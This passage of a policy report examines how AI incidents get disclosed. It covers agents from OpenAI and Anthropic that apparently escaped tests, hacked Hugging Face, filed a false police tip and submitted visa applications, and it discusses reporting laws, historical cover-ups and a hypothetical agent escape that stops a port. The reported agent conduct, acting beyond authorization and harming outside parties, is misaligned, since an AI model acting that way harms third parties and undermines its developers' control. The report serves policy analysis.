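|---|---|---|---|---|
| False murder tip | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days | 83 days |
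| One visa application | May | 8 October | 130 to 160 days | 131 to 161 days |
| 19 visa applications | August | 8 October | 38 to 68 days | 39 to 69 days |

The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay was a failure of detection, since Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the tip and then roughly one to two weeks to tell the police. The second delay is harder to excuse because the police can do something about a false tip only after they learn it is false.

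The harm was small, but a human reader might have taken the tip seriously and sent detectives after an innocent person. In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Outsiders can't easily check its judgment that the other cases were minor. The missing names and details matter most for the most worrying behaviour on the list, running commands on other people's servers.

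### What the White House demanded

The response came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force's leaders include Jay Clayton, the president's AI adviser and director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. They gave Axios a statement demanding more openness, although people in these jobs might have preferred to keep such an incident quiet.

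According to the statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full, Anthropic had contacted the force that day about past incidents involving "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", and had assured officials that the activity was over. The force told the company to be fully and immediately transparent with the organisations involved and with the public. It also expected Anthropic to help the affected organisations, and any Americans who had been harmed, to put things right.

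The rest of the statement applied to every AI company. Companies had to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, remedy any harm, work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a recurrence, and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. Officials called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". They said they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate repairs or a refusal to take responsibility. They added that the government had to protect its own systems and the public, and that innovation was no excuse for compromising national security or public trust.

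Strikingly, officials invoked national security to get a company to release information rather than to keep it secret. But their statement falls well short of a working rule, because it cites no law, does not define an incident, sets no deadline beyond "immediately" and names no penalty. It also leaves unclear whether other companies must make incidents public. Officials explicitly demanded transparency to the public only from Anthropic. The general duty is to "disclose" and "report" incidents, which a company could try to meet by telling only the government and the victim.

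If a federal agency was among the organisations that asked Anthropic not to name them, one part of the government was requesting anonymity while another was demanding transparency. An enforceable rule would have to specify whether an agency may keep its own name out of a report.

### The September accord and its auditors

The statement also mentions a memorandum of understanding that the president had secured with the leading American AI laboratories in September 2026. The memorandum is separate from the unpublished review framework and set December deadlines for outside auditors. Auditors could make a significant difference, because both companies missed things in their own records that an outsider might have questioned sooner.

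It is unclear whether the public will see what the auditors find. The 9 October statement refers to the accord but does not mention audits or promise to publish their results. If only the company and the White House read an audit, it would count as notification, not disclosure, and outsiders could not tell whether a clean result reflected good safety or a narrow scope. The METR and Redwood report is a better precedent because readers could see what the reviewers had examined and concluded, and could notice that the period was short.

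### What the reporting laws would have required

None of the main reporting laws clearly obliged either company to tell the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering the Hugging Face attack. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

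- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

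Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth definition could apply. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke rules without deceiving anyone. The state could answer that the test was meant to measure hacking, not whether agents would escape OpenAI's controls. If the law did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. Counting from 19 July, it had until 3 August. Counting from 5 July, when responders found that someone had taken over an internal system, it had until 20 July, the day before the public announcement. The false murder tip and the visa applications fall well outside all four definitions.

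The public would have learned very little even from a report that the law clearly required, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary every year, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report.

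New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will issue yearly reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned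 this on 20 July, so a report on a cybersecurity breach would have been due by 25 July.

It isn't certain that OpenAI owed the Commission a report. The Act generally excludes research and testing on models that a company hasn't yet put on the market, and the main model involved in the attack was an internal prototype. The Commission has a better argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was commercially available and played a smaller part.

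| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state | Yearly reports from a new office |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish incident reports |
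| White House statement of October 2026 | "Immediately" | Affected organisations and, at least in Anthropic's case, the public | Potentially everything, but without a stated penalty |

These laws mostly concern notification, as China's incident measures do, though China's deadlines can be as short as 30 minutes. A regulator that receives several confidential reports can notice a pattern that no single company would see. But a yearly summary without names would not have told Hugging Face's customers whose agents had broken in.

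The laws are weakest where governments have the most reason for secrecy. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. SB 53 has no blanket military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activities of the federal government. These laws might require a report if an agent escaped from a test on a private company's servers, but probably not if the same agent failed during a lawful military operation.

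### Why these incidents came out

The attack on Hugging Face became public mainly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had announced the attack, called in law enforcement and begun to trace the source before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. By 20 July OpenAI could choose how to describe the incident, but it had little chance of keeping it secret. Its quick admission probably helped. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", The Record reported.

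This doesn't explain Anthropic's October report. The false tip was in a police spam folder and the State Department had processed none of the applications, so neither the police nor the department was likely to find out that an AI model was responsible. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone noticing, so its report is better evidence of willingness to disclose than OpenAI's July announcement.

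Pressure had been building for weeks, however. In late September OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed several more episodes, including a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website, and newspapers reported attempts to hack American government sites. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic found its own cases at about the same time. Once a rival has admitted to this kind of behaviour, a company has good reason to search its own records, and disclosure does it less harm because readers no longer see the problem as one firm's failure. The same thing may have happened in July, when Anthropic's first disclosure followed OpenAI's by nine days. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

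Legal duties seem to have mattered less. No reporting law obviously covered a false tip, and both companies published far more than any of these laws would have made public. The risk of a later investigation may still have influenced them, since Anthropic would have looked much worse if the White House had found the visa applications first.

Owning the information also helped the companies disclose the incidents. They ran the tests on their own models, and no official needed to approve what they wrote. They could describe what the agents had done without revealing how anyone builds a frontier model. Software makers could also repair many of the flaws. None of these advantages would exist if an agent failed inside a classified network.

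### The incidents missing from the record

Nobody can tell from a list of disclosed incidents how often companies conceal others. Ten published cases could be nearly all the incidents or a tiny fraction of them. Incidents with a victim outside the company are also more likely to be disclosed, so the list probably exaggerates how often incidents affect outsiders and how quickly the public hears about them.

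On 26 September Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many of these incidents had not become public. The number is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the cases were not known to have harmed anyone. A separate public report on each would not be useful, so someone has to choose which to report. At present, that is mostly the company whose model was involved.

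Many of the undisclosed cases may be ones that nobody has recognised yet. Anthropic's January incident stayed undisclosed for seven months because nobody had recognised it. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than a company that searches 141,000, and will look worse as a result.

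## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases contain at least twelve separate secrets. The table lists them roughly by date and shows how long each was hidden from the public, counting from the event or, for EternalBlue, from the first use of the flaw.

| Case | What stayed hidden | From whom | For how long | How it came out | Agreement between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
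| B-29 crash (*Reynolds*), 1948 | Cause | Widows, courts, the contractor | About 50 years | Routine declassification | None |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Event, consequences, cause | Soviet public and other states, though the CIA knew part | 19 years to an exile's account, over 31 to an official one | Exiled scientist, then published ecology papers | None |
| Windscale, 1957 | Full findings on the cause | British public | 30 years | Thirty-year rule on records | None on accidents |
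| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Cause | Residents, local doctors, other states | 13 years | Émigré press and American accusations, then Yeltsin's admission and outside research | None from the leak itself |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Event, then consequences and design flaws | Soviet public and other states | Under three days for the event, years for the rest | Fallout in Sweden, then foreign checks of Soviet data | Notification convention, five months later |
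| SARS, 2002–03 | Event, then scale | Chinese public, other provinces, the WHO | Three months for the event, two more for the scale | Text messages, spread abroad, a surgeon's letter | Revised health regulations, 2005 |
| EternalBlue, to 2017 | Method | Microsoft and its customers | More than five years | Theft | None |
| Tests of Mythos on classified networks, 2026 | Extent of the flaws | Public and other states | Continuing | A senator's remark | None |
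| American review of frontier models, 2026 | Rules and test results | Public, possibly allies | Continuing | Partly through leaks and a lawsuit | None |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | Who was responsible | Victim and public | 10 days | Victim's announcement, then OpenAI's own alert | Alert channel with China two months later, link uncertain |
| Anthropic's false police tip and visa applications, 2026 | Event, mostly because nobody had noticed it | Agencies and public | One to five months | Company's own search | None |
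| Encryption weaknesses, 2026 | Method and affected algorithms | Nearly everyone outside two governments and a few companies | Continuing | Official announcement that they exist | None |

The table can include only secrets that at least partly came out. Any accident that a government has hidden completely is missing, so the table probably makes secrecy look more fragile than it is.

### What ended the secrecy

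Among the accidents before 2026 that governments tried to hide altogether, the ones exposed fastest had caused harm that crossed a border. Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout within about two days, and airline passengers carried SARS abroad. The Kyshtym fallout and the Sverdlovsk spores landed inside the Soviet Union, and in both cases Moscow denied responsibility for more than a decade.

However, a trace detected in another country is better evidence that an event happened than of what caused it. European laboratories tracked the ruthenium detected in 2017 back to the southern Urals, but they could not make anyone explain the release. Someone also has to measure the trace and be willing to disclose it, as Sweden was after Chernobyl in 1986.

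Victims outside the responsible organisation can usually prove that they were harmed, but seldom why. The widows in *Reynolds* knew the plane had crashed, and the families in Sverdlovsk knew their relatives had died, but the widows waited decades to learn the cause and the families waited more than ten years. Hugging Face did much better because it had its own server records and investigators, and no official told it to keep quiet.

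Insiders supplied much of the information that victims could not. Jiang Yanyong's letter changed Chinese policy within weeks, while the Sverdlovsk pathologists kept their tissue samples for more than a decade before they published. Timing and courage partly explain the difference, but Jiang also had a foreign magazine willing to print his figures.

The public benefited least when a rival discovered the secret. The CIA learned of Kyshtym and said nothing, and the hacking group Buckeye used the NSA's tools itself. A rival government or spy often gains more from knowing a secret than from announcing it. Commercial rivals have behaved differently so far. Anthropic followed OpenAI's July disclosure with one of its own.

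Nobody exposed the Windscale report or the B-29 report at all. They came out because the files had grown old.

### Which of these an AI incident would have

An agent that misbehaves on the open internet leaves records on other people's servers, sometimes in other countries. These records are the closest AI equivalent to fallout, but they are harder to trace to their source. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI model had sent the false murder tip, and even Hugging Face apparently had not identified its attacker when OpenAI contacted it.

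An incident that stays inside a company's network leaves no trace abroad and harms no one outside the company, so disclosure depends mainly on insiders. The public knows about Alibaba's agent ROME only because researchers chose to write about it. A large company has many insiders, and they can usually describe a failure without committing a crime, though a confidentiality agreement may deter them.

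There is little hope that employees will disclose an incident on a classified network, because they may go to prison for talking. Otherwise, the public must rely on declassification, perhaps decades later, or on a remark like Senator Warner's about Mythos, which outsiders cannot check.

Secrecy about a dangerous capability will probably fail sooner than secrecy about an accident. Anyone with a similar model may discover the same capability, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they separately found weaknesses in encryption, whereas a foreign laboratory cannot rerun an accident that happened once, in one place. However, publishing the capability can do more harm than disclosing the accident.

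### What an observer can infer from silence

If outsiders cannot detect an incident, they have to decide what to infer when a government reports none. The following example uses hypothetical rates because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of a serious AI incident each year, and its government would disclose half of such incidents. Over 100 years, 20 would have an incident. The government would disclose 10 of these incidents and stay silent in the remaining 90 years. An incident would have occurred in 10 of those 90 silent years, so an observer who hears nothing in a given year should put the chance of one at 10 in 90, or about 11 per cent.

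If an observer expects incidents in 20 of every 100 years, a government that discloses 95 per cent of them would be silent in 81 years and would be concealing an incident in only one of those. Its silence in a given year would lower the observer's estimate of the chance of an incident that year from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the government never disclosed incidents, it would be silent in all 100 years, and the estimate would stay at 20 per cent. Silence can therefore reassure rivals if a government has a good record of admitting accidents, but not if it is secretive, even when nothing has gone wrong.

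Observers also have to guess how open a government is. Suppose they think it equally likely that a country discloses 95 per cent of incidents or none. After a year with no disclosures, they would put the chance of a hidden incident at about 12 per cent. If they then discover an incident that the government hid, the odds become 20 to 1 that the government is the secretive kind, because a secretive government hides an incident in 20 years out of 100 and an open one in only one. After that, a year with no disclosures lowers their estimate of the chance that an incident occurred only from 20 per cent to about 19.

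Once a government is caught in a cover-up, people may have little reason to take its silence as a sign that nothing has gone wrong. They may also doubt what it does report, as happened with Moscow's first death toll from Chernobyl.

A government can rebuild trust by reporting something that nobody else would have found. The government in the example never discloses, so it would never make such a report. Anthropic, a company rather than a government, made this kind of admission when it reported the visa applications.

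The arithmetic assumes that a government is equally likely to disclose every serious incident. But a government may report its minor failures promptly and hide the worst one, earning trust it does not deserve. Observers would notice only if they could independently check the serious cases.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspection is the obvious independent check, but states may resist it because inspectors also learn things that would help the other side in a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit a weapon, even though both would often save money by doing so. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in.

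In their model, one state may build a weapon in secret while another watches. In each period, the secret programme succeeds with probability λ, and the other state then finds out, because a newly armed state wants to use its advantage in bargaining. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. The chance that the other state discovers the cheating in each period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ), or 37 per cent if λ is 10 per cent and τ is 30 per cent.

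An agreement can last only if the expected loss from being caught cheating is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of building the weapon. This sets a minimum for τ. If satellites and spies can detect enough, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, the first state has to open its sites, which raises τ but also reveals its weaknesses to its rival. Beyond some point, the rival gains more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the agreement, which sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

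The theory fits several episodes well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had in store.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that guarded him. He had reason to, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons, and that inference helped to start a war in 2003. American analysts had earlier drawn much the same inference from Soviet silence about Sverdlovsk, and had been right that the Soviet Union had a weapons programme.

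The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would detect banned missiles leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that its generals were using secrecy mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposure would embarrass them without weakening the country. A government deciding whether to hide an AI accident could usefully ask whether its own officials are also using secrecy mostly to avoid embarrassment.

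Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't prove that fear of inspection caused most failures to agree. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* sensibly objects that the ability to verify a deal matters only once both sides want one.

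AI looks like a hard case for inspection. The same chips and software serve civilian and military purposes, and Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. Logs that could prove no incident had happened would also contain training methods and details of a company's defences.

An agreement to report accidents requires less of states than an agreement to limit weapons, though, because hiding an accident mostly spares a state embarrassment, while hiding a weapon may give it a decisive advantage. In the model, a smaller temptation to cheat lowers the minimum τ, so fairly weak monitoring might be enough. This would not hold for an accident that revealed an unexpectedly powerful system, which a government would have strong reasons to hide.

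### Secrets that an international body can keep

States sometimes want to reveal what they know, but doing so would be too damaging. During the wars in Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders then destroyed the graves. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* calls this a disclosure dilemma. It arises only when a state stands to gain from proving its point and to lose from showing its evidence. Leaving out the sensitive parts often doesn't help, because nobody then has a reason to believe the rest.

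Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can help if it is good at keeping secrets. A government gives the body evidence in confidence, the body checks the evidence, and the public hears only the conclusion. After the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules of this kind, the United States handed over intelligence that helped to indict Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure for confidential material.

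*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) reports statistical evidence from nuclear inspections that when the International Atomic Energy Agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Other pressures on nuclear programmes may have been growing at the same time, so the effect of better protection is hard to isolate, but it is in the direction the paper's theory predicts.

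Sverdlovsk was a nearly ideal case for review by a trusted body, because other governments could not see the classified evidence behind the American accusation. Such a body could have examined the evidence, and might also have noticed that the Americans had greatly overestimated the size of the anthrax release.

It is less clear that such a body would have helped with Kyshtym. It could have lessened the CIA's worry about its informants, but not the agency's later wish to stay out of the American debate about nuclear waste.

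Carnegie and Carson recognise two other weaknesses. Governments can choose which secrets to hand over, and so influence which countries an international body investigates. The procedure also makes the body more secretive, so the public has to trust conclusions it can't check. Their theory is mainly about exposing other states' breaches or defending one's own record. Confidentiality makes it less damaging for a government to confess to an accident nobody suspects, but the government still gains nothing by confessing.

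### When it is dangerous to know a rival's progress

Two mathematical models suggest that openness between rivals can backfire. Both are about how capable each competitor is, not about accidents, so they bear only indirectly on whether to report an incident.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to create a transformative AI system. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses how carefully to work, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a caution of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as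 bad as a disaster.

The authors calculated the risk if nobody knows anyone's ability, if each team knows only its own, and if everyone knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

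Ignorance is safest in both rows of the table, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead gains little by taking risks. Which of the other two columns is worse differs between the rows, depending on how bitter the rivalry is and how much ability counts compared with cutting corners. If teams know only their own ability, the weak ones take the risks, so disaster requires a weak team to win. If teams also know their rivals' ability, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close behind.

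Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a two-country version. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory nearly certain. A country that leads by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 98 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 20. In their plotted simulation, which assumed high enmity, public knowledge of both countries' abilities was safer than private knowledge up to a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above that. Learning its rival's ability may lead a country to give up racing if it is far behind, or to abandon caution if it is close.

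Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how disclosure can slow or speed up a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, built quickly. By 1961 the Americans had 40 such missiles and the Soviets four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think honest disclosure might have prevented that build-up. But when the Soviets openly launched Sputnik, the Americans saw that the race was close and hurried to catch up. These examples make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because the authors chose them as illustrations.

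Both models assume that every competitor already knows how dangerous it is to cut corners. They therefore leave out the main benefit of reporting accidents, which is that competitors who don't know the danger may learn that their own precautions are too weak. The models also leave out negotiation. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement would need, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research.

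The models are still a reason to be careful about what goes into a report. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI warned other companies about their test environments, but it also revealed what an unreleased prototype could do. A competitor that had thought it was level with OpenAI might have responded by working faster. A report that focused on what failed, with little about the system's best performance, would reveal less about its capabilities, though the failure and the performance are often the same thing.

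### Whether secrecy prevents agreements

Chernobyl and SARS both led to binding rules, while Kyshtym, which the Soviet government kept secret for decades, led to none. This supports the idea that secrecy removes the shock that would otherwise bring governments to negotiate. States probably would not have adopted a notification convention in 1986 if they had never detected the fallout from Chernobyl, or had believed it came from somewhere else.

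The two accidents that led to agreements also spread danger across many borders, so other governments had their own citizens to protect. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of foreign harm. Sverdlovsk suggests that publicity alone may do little, since the American accusation of 1980 was widely reported but led to a quarrel rather than an agreement. Other factors also helped both agreements, a Soviet proposal in one case and a revision already under way in the other.

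Confidentiality can also increase sharing, because governments might otherwise disclose nothing. The nuclear convention lets a state supply follow-up details in confidence, and the missile treaty might have failed if inspectors had been allowed to see everything. A minister can still decide to negotiate after reading a frightening report in private.

However, a danger is easier to ignore when few people know about it. The CIA kept its reports about Kyshtym secret, and Soviet reactor designers did not fix the flaw in the control rods. In both cases, the people who knew did not have to answer to voters, journalists or foreign governments who also knew. If an AI accident is kept secret, the few officials who know about it may feel little pressure to act, even if they understand the danger well.

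### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are now trying confidential notification for AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. On 21 September, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

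The channel may be an example of incident-driven cooperation, but only in part. The leaders agreed to talk two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They announced the channel two months after the attack, following weeks of public calls for stricter regulation. The attack could have made an existing plan more urgent, much as Chernobyl strengthened Gorbachev's position on inspections, but no published account shows that the attack had this effect.

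Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing models before release. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

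A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed alert threshold, neither government can tell whether the other's silence means that nothing serious has happened or that the other government defines "serious" differently.

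Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but does not explain what these are. It adds that Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the mood was friendly but the dispute over chips remained unsettled.

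Opinions differ about what the talks are for. The experts Lim and Kok consulted saw room for the two countries to cooperate on shared weaknesses, such as those in cybersecurity, but also saw deep mistrust. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, argued that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. That is good advice, because officials who have never spoken will find it hard to judge whether an alarming message is sincere.

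In July, former American officials made a more self-interested case for safety talks, saying the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may help to persuade sceptics in Washington, but Coe and Vaynman would expect it to make Beijing hold back. Chinese officials can read it too, and American officials must assume that China hopes to learn as much from them.

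Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese news organisation Caixin after the Shenzhen summit, thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared requirements could prevent some accidents, and would not depend on either government's willingness to admit to one. But compliance would need checking, which would be difficult without seeing a company's tests.

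The alert channel requires no inspections and so avoids that problem, but neither side can tell what the other has left out. Its first messages will probably matter more for trust than for safety. If Beijing or Washington used it to report an incident that the other could not have discovered, that government's later silence would be more believable. If a leak showed that one of them had hidden a serious accident after promising to report it, the two could end up trusting each other less than if they had never set up the channel.

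## Ways to report an incident while protecting technical secrets

Neither the United States nor China has published what an alert over their new channel would contain. Whoever drafts the form could start by separating the event, its consequences and the method.

### One accident and four audiences

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent under a Pentagon contract. The agent escapes, exploits an unknown flaw in a remote-access program and stops the cranes at the port of Rotterdam for 14 hours. It also copies files from a shipping line's servers in Shanghai. Nobody ordered any of this. Each audience could reasonably hear the following:

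| Field | Public | Port and shipping line | Allied governments | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An agent escaped from a test and entered two networks | The same, with times and internet addresses to look for in their logs | As for the victims | As for the public, but immediately, and whether the agent has stopped |
| Consequences | Hours lost, any injuries, kinds of data copied | Every machine and file the agent touched | Totals, and which other systems may be at risk | What the agent did on Chinese servers |
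| Company responsible | Its name | Its name and a contact | Its name and the model's version | Its name |
| Military link | The test was for the Pentagon | The same | The purpose of the test, in confidence | The test was for the Pentagon, and nobody ordered an attack |
| Software flaw | Details after a patch | How to block it, immediately | Details, in confidence | How to block it, immediately |
| Failed safeguard | General cause | General cause | A full account for their testing bodies | General cause |
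| Agent's techniques and best performance | Nothing | Only the traces needed for cleaning up | By separate agreement | Nothing |

American officials would probably resist telling Beijing about the Pentagon's part. But the shipping company's logs may already show a break-in from an American address, and the company may have to report it to Chinese regulators within hours. If Washington stays silent, Chinese officials have to guess whether the break-in was an attack. Confirming what is already on the company's servers reveals little.

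The software flaw is harder to protect, because a skilled reader can infer where to look for it from advice to switch off one remote-access program, and anything the shipping line learns may reach Chinese intelligence. The US government could give everyone the same advice on the same day, so that no government gets a head start. Or it could wait a few days if the maker can produce a patch that quickly, but waiting months would leave other ports exposed.

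The general cause of the safeguard's failure is probably the most useful detail to share with other developers. If the agent got out through a server meant only to download software updates, any laboratory in the world can check its own server without learning anything about how to build the agent.

### A delay with an end date

American securities law already requires companies to disclose cyber incidents promptly, with an exception for national security. A 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, requires a listed company to report a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The report must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that companies do not have to say whether the problem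 is fixed or the incident is still going on.

The Attorney General can postpone the report in three stages:

- up to 30 days, if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety;
- up to another 30 days, if that risk continues;
- up to 60 more days in extraordinary circumstances, for national security only, as Crowell & Moring's *FBI Offers Pathway to Request Delay of SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* explains.

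That makes 120 days. Any longer delay needs a special order from the SEC.

Many federal contractors hoped that the exception would apply broadly, according to the National Law Review. The Department of Justice (2023) took a narrower view in its guidance. The department considers whether publishing would be dangerous rather than whether the incident was, and says that publication is dangerous less often. A company that has asked for a delay must still file within the four days if the Attorney General hasn't decided by then (Skadden, 2023).

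No precise public count of the delays exists. *Cybersecurity* (2024), a post on a site for corporate lawyers, relayed a report that companies had used the provision "several times" in about its first six months. AT&T's case is the best known. In April 2024 the company learned that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T reported the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it. Its filing gave the dates of both decisions, so the public learned of the delays as well as the theft.

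An agency that wanted to hide an incident could classify it to avoid the time limit, because another SEC rule lets companies leave classified information out of their filings. A similar rule for AI would have to let companies omit a classified description of the method but still require them to report that an incident happened. Congress would probably have to put this in a statute, since a regulator can't overrule the president on what is secret. Officials would object that in a few cases, disclosing the event would itself reveal a secret programme. For those cases, the law could require a named senior official to decide in writing every few months whether to keep the incident secret, and to send Congress a copy.

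The SEC rule would also miss many AI accidents. It doesn't cover privately held companies, and it concerns incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. If an agent damaged only someone else's network, its developer might have nothing to report. A 120-day delay is also long when companies release new models every few weeks.

### Publishing numbers and edited court opinions

Surveillance is at least as secret as AI development, yet American law requires the government to publish some facts about it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that a secret court had allowed the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which requires officials to review each of the court's opinions that contains a significant interpretation of the law and release as much as practicable. If national security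 requires them to withhold an opinion, they must publish an unclassified summary. The Act also requires yearly statistics on how often agencies use certain powers.

One of the edited opinions, from April 2022 and released 13 months later, showed that the FBI had searched a foreign-intelligence database for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Voters learned about the abuse even though officials kept intelligence methods hidden. Congress tightened the rules on such searches in 2024.

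The statistics are harder to use because a total can look alarming without context. The government reported up to 3.4 million FBI searches for Americans' data in 2021, but about 1.9 million of them came from a single investigation of foreign hackers. A count of AI incidents would have the same problem, so it would need at least a severity scale and a sentence on each of the worst cases.

It would also need exact numbers. Companies may publish the number of secret surveillance demands they receive only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499. This makes sense if the aim is to keep a spy from learning whether anyone has asked about him. For serious AI incidents, the difference between none and one matters most, and a band that starts at zero would hide it.

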